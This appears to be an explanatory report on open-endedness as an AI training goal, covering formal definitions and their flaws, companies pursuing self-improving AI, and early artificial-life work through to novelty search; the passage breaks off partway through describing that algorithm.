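# Open-endedness as a goal for AI training, and what it means for safety

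## What does it mean to train an AI for open-endedness?

In artificial intelligence research, a system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. The standard example is evolution, which still produces new kinds of organism after some four billion years. Some AI researchers want to give machines the same property by having them invent their own tasks, solve them and build on the solutions. Ordinary training instead pushes a system towards one measure of success that people set in advance. According to *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the term became common in the 1990s in the study of artificial life (lifelike processes in software). Several companies that hope to build AI more capable than any human now include open-endedness in their plans.

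### Fixed objectives and processes without a last task

Most AI training uses a fixed objective, a measure of performance that engineers choose in advance. They assemble data or tasks, then run a procedure that adjusts the system until its score stops improving. A language model in its first phase of training is scored on how well it predicts the next word in a huge but finite body of text, while a chess program may be scored on the share of games it wins. A fixed objective lets anyone check whether training worked and compare rival systems on the same scale. But once a system has solved every task in a given set, it has nothing more to learn from them.

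An open-ended process has no last task, because each result makes further ones possible. Recursive, a start-up that wants to build self-improving AI, gives two examples on its home page, Darwinian evolution and the evolution of human culture, including science. It says both "grow an archive of interestingly different discoveries". In evolution, offspring differ slightly from their parents, the survivors pass on their differences, and the cycle repeats. This cycle produced eyes and brains without having either as a goal. Each new species also changes the conditions for others. Insects, for example, could not live off nectar before there were flowers. Recursive also says the two processes "have no ceiling". Neither has visibly hit one yet, but the record of one planet is not enough to know that none exists.

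Science follows a similar cycle but selects differently. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and a co-founder of Recursive, explained to Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that researchers turn an idea into an experiment, check whether the data support it, and choose the next experiment accordingly. Scientists choose each question with some idea of where it might lead, whereas mutations occur without such foresight. AI systems that aim at open-endedness take variation and a growing archive from evolution, and they take from science the judgement that some questions deserve more effort than others.

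### The parts of an open-ended system

Evolutionary search imitates evolution in software. A program holds a population of candidates (such as images, robot controllers, or pieces of code), makes altered copies of them, keeps some of the copies, and repeats. The results depend mostly on the rule for which copies to keep. If the program keeps whatever scores highest on one measure, evolutionary search is another way of pursuing a fixed objective. If it keeps whatever differs enough from the candidates already in its store, which researchers call an archive, the archive grows more varied.

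Picbreeder, a website that no longer exists, is a simple example of open-endedness. Visitors picked the pictures they found interesting, the site generated variants of them, and the next visitor could carry on from there. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* reports that faces, animals, vehicles and skulls emerged over many generations of choices by many people, though nobody had set a target. It also describes an attempt to rerun the process with AI models in place of the visitors.

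The other common method is reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation and acts. When the outcome is good it receives a reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that determines how it acts on what it observes. Reinforcement learning needs a supply of tasks, and an automatic curriculum can help by choosing the next ones, favouring tasks that the agent can nearly do over those it has mastered or has no hope of solving. Hughes and colleagues discuss the example of AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. The training procedure gave priority to the variants from which the agent was likely to learn most. People had designed the space of variants, so the curriculum chose among tasks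 that the simulator already made possible.

More recent systems add a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, such as much of the text on the internet, and used for many purposes. In an open-ended search, the model can write plausible variations on an existing program or task, whereas random mutations would mostly break it. Because it has learned from a great deal of human writing, it can also estimate which variations people would find interesting. Hughes and colleagues do not consider a foundation model open-ended on its own, because its training data do not change.

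Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer, the person or machine that tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. An artifact is any product of the system that someone examines, such as an image, a policy, a task, a program, or a scientific paper. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. It is open-ended only for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs both new and instructive. A mouse may find every design new but can learn nothing from the sequence, while a superintelligent alien would understand all the designs and might find nothing new.

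### Property, method and goal

People use "open-ended" to describe what a system produces, how it is trained, or what its builders want to achieve. Any of these can be open-ended without the others.

Open-endedness is a property of a system's output, however the system came to produce it. AlphaGo, the program with which DeepMind beat the world's best Go players, trained largely by playing against itself, and its fixed objective was to win the game. Hughes and colleagues still count its successive policies as open-ended for human observers. Expert players found its moves surprising and could improve by studying them, yet training kept producing policies that beat those players. So a fixed objective does not rule out open-ended output, at least within one game.

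As a method, open-endedness means training procedures that store varied results, generate new tasks, or select for difference instead of for a score. Using such a procedure does not guarantee that the resulting system is open-ended. AdA trained with an automatic curriculum over an enormous number of tasks, but Hughes and colleagues report that its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

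A laboratory that publicly adopts open-endedness as a goal is stating what it hopes to achieve. Establishing whether its systems are open-ended, or even use open-ended methods, requires separate evidence.

The term "open-ended" is also used more loosely, which adds to the confusion. In an interview with Brandom (2026) in *What happens when AI starts building itself?*, Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, gave Genie 3 as an example of open-endedness because, he said, a user can ask for any world and get it. Genie 3 is a DeepMind model that generates interactive virtual worlds. Socher described a wide range of outputs, but most of the novelty comes from the user's requests, and nothing in his description requires one world to build on the last. Researchers also call a task "open-ended" when it has no single right answer, but this is a property of the task and doesn't imply accumulation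 either.

### Two neighbouring ideas

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI model builds a better model, which builds a better one still. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. It can overlap with open-endedness, because a system that rewrites itself might also go on to surprise people. But a loop that only made its own training code faster would still be recursive self-improvement, even if it never produced anything new. Picbreeder, by contrast, kept producing novelties without improving any AI.

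Socher distinguishes open-endedness from recursive self-improvement more clearly than much of the press coverage does. He told Brandom that his company's approach is to "use open-endedness to get to recursive self-improvement", which makes the first a means to the second. Other laboratories pursue recursive self-improvement without open-endedness. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AI models increasingly help to develop their successors and that Google would keep humans in charge of the process. None of his reported remarks concern systems that set their own problems.

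Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from new data after its first training, ideally without forgetting what it learned before. A spam filter that updates every night learns continually, but it may do so for years and still only label messages "spam" or "not spam".

### Who pursues it

Recursive Superintelligence has tied itself most openly to open-endedness. It launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion. The company said the fastest path to superintelligence would be AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". It had published no concrete technical results at that point, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million to build self-improving AI*.

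The founders know the field well. GV, Google's venture capital arm and a lead investor, lists eight: Socher, Tim Rocktäschel, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian, Tim Shi and Clune. Rocktäschel led the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind and is the Hughes paper's last author. GV also says the company's first goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs". That phrase comes from an investor and includes no test for whether a system has reached that goal.

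Technical results followed on 11 June. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. The company reported records on three benchmarks:

- On a contest to train a small language model in five minutes on one chip, the system cut the error on unseen text from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte (lower is better).
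- On a race to train a small model to a set quality, it cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.
- On 235 kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, it raised the mean score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is the estimated optimum.

Recursive says that the system draws on principles of open-ended algorithms, and it may well do so inside the search. But every one of these results is a gain on a fixed objective, and the company picked the benchmarks partly because they have clear metrics. That is a sensible way to test automated research, but it gives no evidence on whether the system would keep finding new things without a supplied metric. In the training race, the system beat the human record by less than 3 percent. In July, Socher nonetheless cited the early results as proof that the system can "outperform years of human optimization", in a press release from Amazon (2026) about its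 410-million-dollar cloud computing agreement with Recursive.

The first product, Flint, came out on 21 October. It is a free coding model that runs on a laptop. According to Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, a small team of people and AI agents built it in under four months, and Recursive's automated research system, the Eureka Machine, worked on the data, the training recipes and the code that runs the model. The system started from a design with 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and tried different configurations. It chose one with 40 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active at a time, for its projected balance of speed and coding skill. Recursive measured Flint's published test scores itself, as Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA que habría sido construido casi en su totalidad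 por otra* (2026) points out.

Flint does not yet meet Socher's own standard for recursive self-improvement. He told Brandom that asking an AI to make some other system better is "just improvement", and that the loop becomes recursive when the AI works on itself. Some months before Flint appeared, Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. Clune, who has a stake in the answer, puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five.

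Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded by former Google researchers in 2023, opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in June 2026. The company's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* promises "open-ended, adaptive architectures that collectively self-improve" and presents them as a way for Japan to compete with less computing power. Sakana AI's earlier work includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps a lineage of variants, built with researchers at the University of British Columbia. As The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race* noted at the launch, no one has yet shown that self-improvement can make up for smaller data centres.

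The laboratory's work since then has focused more on self-improvement than on novelty. Sakana AI's *Recursive Self-Improvement through Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes a method in which one model plays every agent in a team, searches for better ways to organise the team, picks the best by its own judgement, and then trains on that team's work. After two rounds, the model was more efficient, with a score per unit of text written that was 1.2 to 1.6 times the starting level on four research benchmarks. The training tasks were "open-ended" in the sense that they had no single right answer.

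Google DeepMind, where everyone who wrote the Hughes paper worked, has the most elaborate systems for making tasks. Genie 3 generates worlds that an agent can explore, though only for a few minutes at a time when Google DeepMind (2025) announced it in August 2025. The Decoder reported that SIMA 2, an agent that acts in virtual worlds, starts with examples and feedback from DeepMind's Gemini model, then makes its own training data and rates its own performance. DeepMind has combined the two, so that SIMA 2 practises in worlds that Genie 3 creates. Of the companies' projects, this pairing comes closest to the classic picture of a learner and a source of fresh tasks. SIMA 2 still had trouble with long tasks that need many steps of reasoning, according to InfoQ (2025).

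### Two disputed claims

Much of the interest in these projects comes from the claim by Hughes and colleagues that any superhuman AI, which they define as AI that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must be open-ended. They argue that it has to make discoveries that its human-made training data do not contain. If they are right, no amount of training on fixed data alone will be enough to produce superhuman AI.

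The other claim is that open-ended systems are unpredictable by design, and unsafe for that reason. An observer who could foresee every artifact would have nothing left to learn, so a system that stays open-ended must keep surprising its observers. Clune accepts much of this, and writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that open-ended algorithms carry unique risks "because they are creative, can surprise us, and produce endless discovery". He works on them anyway, partly because he thinks someone will build self-improving AI regardless, and partly because the same algorithms can search for an AI system's failures before its users run into them.

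## How can one tell whether a system is open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system produces. Their definition is meant to make precise the researcher Lisa Soros's remark that open-ended systems surprise us "in a way that makes sense in retrospect". The artifacts a system produces must be novel, meaning that later ones are harder to predict than earlier ones, and learnable, meaning that someone who has seen more of them predicts the rest better. Rival definitions look at how a system works, what rewards it receives or what it is built from, and they disagree about quite simple cases.

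### Novelty and learnability

A system $S$ produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3, \ldots$ An observer $O$ sees the first $t$ of them and forms a statistical model, $\hat{X}_t$, which predicts any later artifact. When artifact number $T$ arrives, a loss function measures how wrong the prediction was. Hughes and colleagues write this loss as $\ell(t,T)$. For example, $\ell(10,50)$ is the observer's error in predicting the fiftieth artifact after seeing the first ten. Because chance may affect what the system produces, the conditions use the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$, which one could estimate by averaging the loss over many identical copies of the system.

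A system displays novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

If the observer stops learning at any time $t$, then after every later artifact $T$ there is another artifact $T'$ that the observer would predict less well. The loss doesn't have to rise at every step, and ever smaller increases are enough because the condition sets no minimum.

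A system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here the artifact $T$ stays the same while the observer sees more of the artifacts that came before it. Each additional artifact the observer sees must lower the expected loss on every artifact still to come. A system is open-ended for the observer if it meets both conditions.

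In the paper's informal example, the artifacts are a research laboratory's papers and the observer is a student at another laboratory. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and present-day particle physics harder still, which makes the work novel. The work is also learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student guess what the next one contains.

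The loss function already covers interestingness, so the definition does not mention it. The student cares about a paper's method and ignores its font, so a suitable loss counts mistakes about methods but not fonts. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise the observer could discard the artifacts, make up a novel and learnable sequence, and call the system open-ended on that basis.

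### Televisions, Go players and language models

A television that shows only random noise is a standard test case, because a naive measure of surprise would rate it highly. If every frame is an independent draw from the same distribution, the observer can learn that distribution, and Hughes and colleagues say that the television stops being novel once the observer's model matches it. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it is due to chance, and more watching can't remove it as it can remove epistemic uncertainty, which is due to ignorance. Read literally, the condition rules out the television even before the observer has learned the distribution, because an observer with frozen knowledge expects the same loss on the next frame as on the millionth.

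Now suppose someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary distribution. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but the old channels carry no information about the next one. Watching for longer does not generally lower the loss, so the television fails the learnability condition.

AlphaGo is the main positive example, because its successive policies kept surprising, teaching and beating expert players. This is reasonable evidence, but it does not meet the formal test, because Hughes and colleagues do not report any expert's prediction loss. Losing to a policy is different from failing to predict it, since a club player may know exactly which opening a grandmaster will choose and still lose.

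Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle who already knows the perfect strategy for Go and predicts how each policy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, would fare against it. No policy is ever novel to the oracle. An average player finds the policies novel earlier in training than an expert does, but eventually can no longer work out how to learn from them.

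Open-endedness also does not imply thoroughness. Other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

Foundation models trained on fixed data are not open-ended, for the same reason that the noisy television is not. Because the model learned the distribution of its data, that distribution must be learnable. An observer who can model the same data will eventually have no epistemic uncertainty left, and after that nothing the model produces is novel.

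The argument depends on a very capable observer. No human can hold a large language model's training data in mind, and Hughes and colleagues accept that such a model may appear open-ended to people when the subject is broad enough. They compare it to reading Wikipedia in a well-chosen order, where the articles keep getting harder and each helps with the next until the reader's memory is full. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is, for example, will struggle with the chain rule. They also concede that a model's context, the text it receives while in use, breaks the argument's logic. With some outside check on its results, a model could in principle use its context to recombine ideas in an open-ended way. The conclusion that language models are not open-ended therefore applies to a model by itself, and strictly only for observers who can model its data.

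### Finite records and looser conditions

Researchers have started to apply the definition to their own systems. *ROTATE* (2025), for example, describes a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners and argues that its training process meets both conditions. Such claims are difficult to check because the conditions concern an endless sequence, while every experiment ends. With enough runs to estimate the expected losses, a finite record can refute learnability by showing one case in which a longer history did not help. It can neither confirm nor refute novelty, since the harder artifact might always come later.

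Hughes and colleagues deal with this by adding a time horizon, $\tau$. A system is finitely open-ended with horizon $\tau$ if it is open-ended for $t$ and $T$ below $\tau$, and infinitely open-ended if it remains so however large $\tau$ becomes. For example, they put AdA's horizon at about a month. But taken literally, the novelty condition can't hold within a finite window, because one artifact in the window is the hardest to predict and no later artifact there can be harder. Anyone who uses the finite version has to look for a harder artifact outside the window or accept a rising trend in difficulty instead.

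An appendix restates the definition in terms of compression. The observer encodes each artifact as a string of zeros and ones, with a code $C_{h_t}$ that depends on the history $h_t$ of the first $t$ artifacts. Good predictions make short codes possible, because an observer can reserve the shortest strings for what is most likely. The two conditions become

$$|C_{h_t}(X_{T'})| > |C_{h_t}(X_T)| \qquad\text{and}\qquad |C_{h_{t'}}(X_T)| < |C_{h_t}(X_T)|,$$

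with the same ranges for $t$, $t'$, $T$ and $T'$ as before. For a frozen observer there is always a later artifact that takes more bits to describe, while a longer history reduces the number of bits that a given artifact takes. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that this version is equivalent to the original under suitable conditions, but they do not prove it. They also allow codes that lose some detail, as long as the error in the reconstruction stays below a threshold. As the verdict could depend on the threshold, they suggest comparing whole curves that plot the length of the code against the permitted error.

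The learnability condition is very strict, since a single unhelpful artifact is enough to break it. The paper therefore proposes what it calls a weaker and more practical notion:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\ell(t',T) \ge \ell(t,T)\big) < \delta.$$

Seeing more artifacts may now fail to help, but only with probability below $\delta$. The paper leaves open whether $\delta$ should be constant or vary with $t$, $t'$ and $T$, and suggests loosening the novelty condition in a similar way.

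### A random walk passes the test

The calculations in this part are this report's own and do not appear in Hughes and colleagues' paper. Toss a coin repeatedly, add one for heads, subtract one for tails, and let $X_T$ be the running total after $T$ tosses. This is a random walk whose steps have mean zero and variance one. Someone who has seen the first $t$ totals and wants to keep the squared error low can do no better than to predict the last value seen, $X_t$. The gap between $X_T$ and $X_t$ is the sum of $T-t$ independent steps, and each step adds one to its variance, so

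$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(X_T - X_t)^2\big] = T - t.$$

Given the first ten totals, the expected squared error is 10 for the twentieth total and 20 for the thirtieth. The error keeps rising with $T$, so the walk meets the novelty condition. Given the first fifteen totals, the error for the twentieth falls from 10 to 5. In general, the error falls as $t$ rises, so the walk is also learnable and is therefore open-ended under the definition.

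This is clearly not the intended result. The observer knows the rule from the beginning, and each new total only provides a more recent starting point for predictions. If the observer records the tosses instead of the totals, the same coin behaves like a noisy television. The expected loss is 1 for every $t$ and $T$, so the coin fails both conditions.

Taking an expectation averages over chance but doesn't remove its contribution to the loss. For the noisy television, this contribution is constant, so it affects neither condition. For the random walk, it grows with the distance between $t$ and $T$, and this growth counts as novelty under the definition.

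Hughes and colleagues suggest a remedy in their discussion of related work, which is to subtract an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty from the loss. An observer who knows exactly how the walk works and has seen $t$ totals still faces a variance of $T-t$. Subtracting it gives

$$(T-t)-(T-t)=0$$

for every $t$ and $T$. The loss no longer rises or falls, so the random walk fails both conditions, as it should.

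But the result depends on how much one subtracts. If the observer removes only the chance in the final toss, which has a variance of 1, the remaining loss is $T-t-1$ and the walk again counts as open-ended. Even full subtraction allows other simple systems to pass. Suppose each step is a draw from a bell curve plus the same unknown amount, $\mu$. If the observer starts by treating $\mu$ as a draw from a standard normal distribution, the loss after full subtraction is $(T-t)^2/(t+1)$. This rises with $T$ and falls with $t$, so the system counts as open-ended even though the observer has only one number to learn.

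The verdict therefore depends on the choice of loss. Two people can apply the same conditions to the same coin and disagree, because one scores the totals and the other the tosses, or because they subtract different amounts for chance. Subtracting the noise also fits poorly with the rule that the observer must fix the loss without knowing the system, because the observer must know something about the walk to know that $T-t$ is the right amount. Choosing a method of estimating the noise in advance would follow the rule but could get the amount wrong.

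Restating the definition in terms of compression does not exclude the walk. The average length of an ideal code for $X_T$ grows roughly with half the logarithm of $T-t$, so it also rises with $T$ and falls with $t$. The probabilistic version of learnability excludes the walk for any $\delta$ up to one half. Seeing the 101st total as well as the first hundred makes the prediction of the 200th worse in exactly half of all cases, because the extra toss is as likely to lead away from the final total as towards it. The condition described as weaker is therefore stricter here. However, it would also exclude any system in which a single artifact adds little information compared with the noise, which probably includes most research laboratories.

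### Is the notion subjective?

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) says that the definition "introduces subjectivity" because different observers can judge novelty differently. The paper still adopts the definition because it suits machine learning and gives a structured way to identify risks to the observer. A stronger objection is that no claim about whether a system is open-ended could be objective.

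Hughes and colleagues reply that the definition becomes objective once the observer is fixed. Whether something is visible to the naked eye also depends on the observer, but it is still a matter of fact. Once the observer is fixed, one can prove theorems or run experiments, for example by measuring how well people predict a system's output.

This answers the charge of subjectivity but does not settle which observer to choose. A company could truthfully call its system open-ended by picking an observer with a poor memory, so the claim means little unless the company specifies the observer, the artifacts and the loss. Hughes and colleagues prioritize human observers, especially for safety. A superhuman system with a larger memory might still find itself open-ended after people could no longer follow it. The definition does allow a system to be its own observer, as in the paper's example of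 AlphaGo playing against itself.

Their other reply is that all reasonable observers might eventually agree. This would follow if reasonable prediction approximates Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. They present this as an open question, and it is the weaker reply. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, and the agreement might come far too late to be useful. An ideal Solomonoff predictor would also eventually learn the rule behind anything that a self-contained program generates, so ideal observers might agree only because they found almost every such program predictable, much as the oracle does with Go.

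### Rival definitions

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines open-endedness relative to an observer but does not require learnability. It notes that more than 200 machine learning papers used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022 and that very few tried to define it. Under its definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time $t$, the process generates something new to that observer at some later time. The process must therefore generate infinitely many distinct things.

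This definition is broad. A television whose random frames never repeat can qualify if the observer regards each frame as new. An agent whose goals are to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3 can also qualify. The Hughes definition excludes this agent because anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict every later goal. Sigaud and colleagues give the counting example themselves, along with an agent that aims for ever higher speeds approaching its maximum. To exclude such cases, they suggest more demanding observers, or processes that keep generating new kinds of goal as well as new goals of each kind. They admit that even the new kinds could be trivial.

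They also acknowledge that confirming that an agent meets their definition would take infinite time. The earliest use of "open-ended" they found for intelligent machines, by Reader in 1969, involved a similar problem. Reader argued that nobody could prove a machine intelligent by comparing it with people task by task, because people can master an endless range of tasks.

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, look at the mechanism instead of the observer's predictions. They propose four conditions that any open-ended evolutionary system must meet:

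1. Individuals must satisfy some nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. On Earth, they must develop a working reproductive apparatus.
2. New individuals must create new ways to satisfy the criterion, as trees did for giraffes.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The way the system represents individuals must not limit their size and complexity.

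The paper that proposes the four conditions leaves open whether they are sufficient, so they can rule a system out but cannot establish that it is open-ended. AlphaGo would not qualify, since it has no population of reproducing individuals and the rules for winning are fixed from the start. An evolving world could meet all four conditions and still fail the Hughes definition if its creatures became too strange for the observer to learn from. Hughes and colleagues describe learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion, but the resemblance is loose, because the criterion restricts which creatures reproduce, whereas learnability concerns what an observer can predict.

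Soros and Stanley tested the second condition in Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. A creature may reproduce only if it finds a place whose colours match its own and plants itself there. Successful creatures stay in the world, so their colours create new places for others. In the control runs, creatures could not sense one another, which removed those opportunities. Soros and Stanley ran each version five times in each of two worlds, with 50,000 reproductions per run. Every normal run spread beyond its initial state, and no control run did. They measured how varied the creatures' paths were by the variance in their positions. This averaged 1,273 in normal runs and 380 in control runs in one world, and 1,579 and 625 in the other.

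The difference is large, but the experiment's design made it likely, because creatures that cannot see new colours have nowhere new to plant. The experiment also tested only one of the four conditions, in one artificial world, and could not show that the variety would continue. Soros's later dissertation, *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, describes further experiments in Chromaria and notes that the field still has no empirically validated theory of what open-ended evolution requires.

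Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability do not indicate whether an agent is getting better at anything. An agent might produce new and learnable policies forever without improving. They work with bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, like a gambler choosing among slot machines, and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts, $\theta$. Their central quantity is the bit-equivalent of a reward level $\rho$:

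$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta;A).$$

Here $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward for action $A$, and $\mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the choice of action reflects the unknown facts. $B_\rho$ is therefore the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn $\rho$ on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over time, grows at least in proportion to time.

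Most familiar bandit problems fail this test. With $K$ slot machines, specifying which one to play takes at most $\log K$ units of information, so the bit-equivalent can never exceed $\log K$, however much else there is to discover. Even with infinitely many machines, the bit-equivalent grows no faster than the logarithm of time if the machines' average payoffs are independent draws from one distribution.

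The paper then constructs an environment that passes the test, the "insatiable linear bandit". It is like an endless row of switches, each with an unknown payoff. The payoffs average $-1$ with a standard deviation of 1, so only about one switch in six is worth turning on, but there is always another good one to find. An agent that considers only the first $M$ switches soon reaches a limit. Thompson sampling, a standard method that acts on a random guess drawn from the agent's current beliefs, fails when it considers all the switches at once, because it turns on too many bad ones. It succeeds if the agent gradually increases the number of switches it considers.

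The Hughes definition could exclude this environment. If the artifacts are the payoffs, revealed one switch at a time, they are independent draws from a known distribution, so earlier payoffs do not help predict later ones. The two definitions disagree in the opposite direction about Go. Go has a finite number of complete strategies, so if one treats each strategy as a slot machine, the bit-equivalent has a ceiling and Go is not open-ended. Zhu and Van Roy define open-endedness only for bandits, where actions do not change the situation the agent faces next, so their definition does not yet cover evolution or scientific research. They acknowledge the restriction to bandits as a limitation.

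*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) focuses on what a system could build. It starts with a set $P$ of primitives, basic elements such as objects or the operation of comparing two things, and a set $C$ of ways to combine them. The closure, $\mathcal{L}(P,C)$, contains everything that can be made by combining the primitives repeatedly. For example, the natural numbers are the closure of zero under "add one", an infinite set from a single short rule. In one place the paper defines a system as open-ended if its closure is infinite. It then adds that the closure must also be useful and come from a minimal set of primitives. Size alone is not the criterion, because a bloated set of primitives gives an infinite closure just as easily.

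Under this account, a foundation model trained on fixed data could count as open-ended if it had learned suitable primitives and ways to combine them, because the account concerns what the model could produce. POET, which evolves training environments together with agents, fits less well. Momennejad and Raileanu argue that it reuses whole behaviours without breaking them down into reusable parts. They also criticise the Hughes definition for measuring only outcomes. That criticism is fair, but someone still has to decide which tasks a closure must cover to count as useful, which is much like choosing an observer.

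Other researchers think a fixed set of rules can never be enough for open-endedness. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a fixed system may follow many paths but stays within a predefined space of possibilities, and that strong open-endedness requires a system to change the rules by which it reaches future states. By this standard, counting is not open-ended, however long it continues. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) similarly argues that a system can keep improving within a fixed language without becoming able to construct a new one. It also acknowledges a difficulty for its own theory, which is that every physical system is finite, so no individual architecture can be an unlimited source of novelty. Either real systems fall short of the standard or their novelty comes from outside the individual. The question is more manageable over a finite period, because people can at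 least measure whether a system's artifacts became harder to predict during that time and whether studying them helped people predict them.

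## Why would a search without a goal find what a goal-directed search misses?

Researchers in artificial life spent much of the 1990s trying to start evolution inside a computer and keep it going. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra, one of the best-known early systems. Most simulations of evolution at the time used a fitness function, a formula that scores each individual to determine which ones reproduce. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, called such simulations "dead ended" because the individuals in them could never find a new way to succeed.

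The creatures in Tierra are short programs that copy themselves inside a shared memory of about 60,000 instructions and take turns on the processor. Random errors occasionally flip a bit. Once the memory is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and ones that make mistakes. No formula defines a good program, so the programs that spread are those that copy themselves before the reaper deletes them.

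Ray started each run of Tierra with one hand-written program of 80 instructions. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* shows how flipping a single bit could produce a parasite. Programs in Tierra find their own parts by searching for short marker patterns, and the flipped bit turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, which left its offspring without a copying routine. But Tierra lets programs run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it, so the offspring reproduced by using a neighbour's copying routine.

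Programs of 79 instructions that resisted these parasites then became dominant, until a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. Hyper-parasites also evolved, whose code took control of a parasite's processor when the parasite ran it and made the processor copy the hyper-parasite from then on. After the parasites went extinct, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, followed by 27-instruction cheats that sat between those neighbours and exploited them. Ray designed none of these programs, which evolved over about a billion executed instructions.

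It did not continue in the same way. In Ray's longest runs, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time, then jumped to between 400 and 800 and remained there. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the programs in a run that favoured neither long nor short ones and found that they grew longer without becoming more complex. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes similar trouble in later systems. PolyWorld, a simulated ecology, produced flocking and foraging before innovation slowed. Another system, Geb, passed a statistical test for unbounded evolution but produced far less variety than nature.

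Researchers usually responded by building more detailed worlds. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, tried the much simpler approach of rewarding new forms directly. If the aim is for evolution to keep producing new forms, a program can reward them without simulating a world. Lehman and Stanley acknowledged that this changes the question, since most of their colleagues wanted evolution to keep producing useful adaptations, not just new forms.

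### Deception

Their other motive came from engineering, where engineers normally give evolutionary search a fitness function that rises as a candidate gets closer to the goal. But reaching a goal sometimes requires moving away from it first. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when the wearer pulls and loosens when the wearer pushes both fingers further in. A search that scored each move by how far out the fingers were would keep pulling. Lehman and Stanley call a score deceptive if following it leads the search away from the solution.

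Teaching two-legged robots to walk is a more practical case. Nearly all the first candidates fall over. If the score is the distance covered, the robot that topples furthest wins. A robot that swings its legs in a promising rhythm but drops on the spot scores badly, and the search discards it. The rhythm is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable without resembling it.

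Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve in a reasonable time. Goal-directed evolution therefore fails on deceptive problems by definition, so the question is how many problems are deceptive. Their rule of thumb is that the more ambitious the goal, the less useful the score becomes as a guide. Their *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) supports this rule with experiments on increasingly difficult problems. The rule is plausible, but experiments on problems that small programs can solve provide little evidence about very ambitious goals.

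### Novelty search, step by step

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, introduced an algorithm that ignores the goal. It changes only one part of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, the rule for which candidates reproduce:

1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour as a list of numbers. For a robot in a maze, this can be just the coordinates of the place where it stops.
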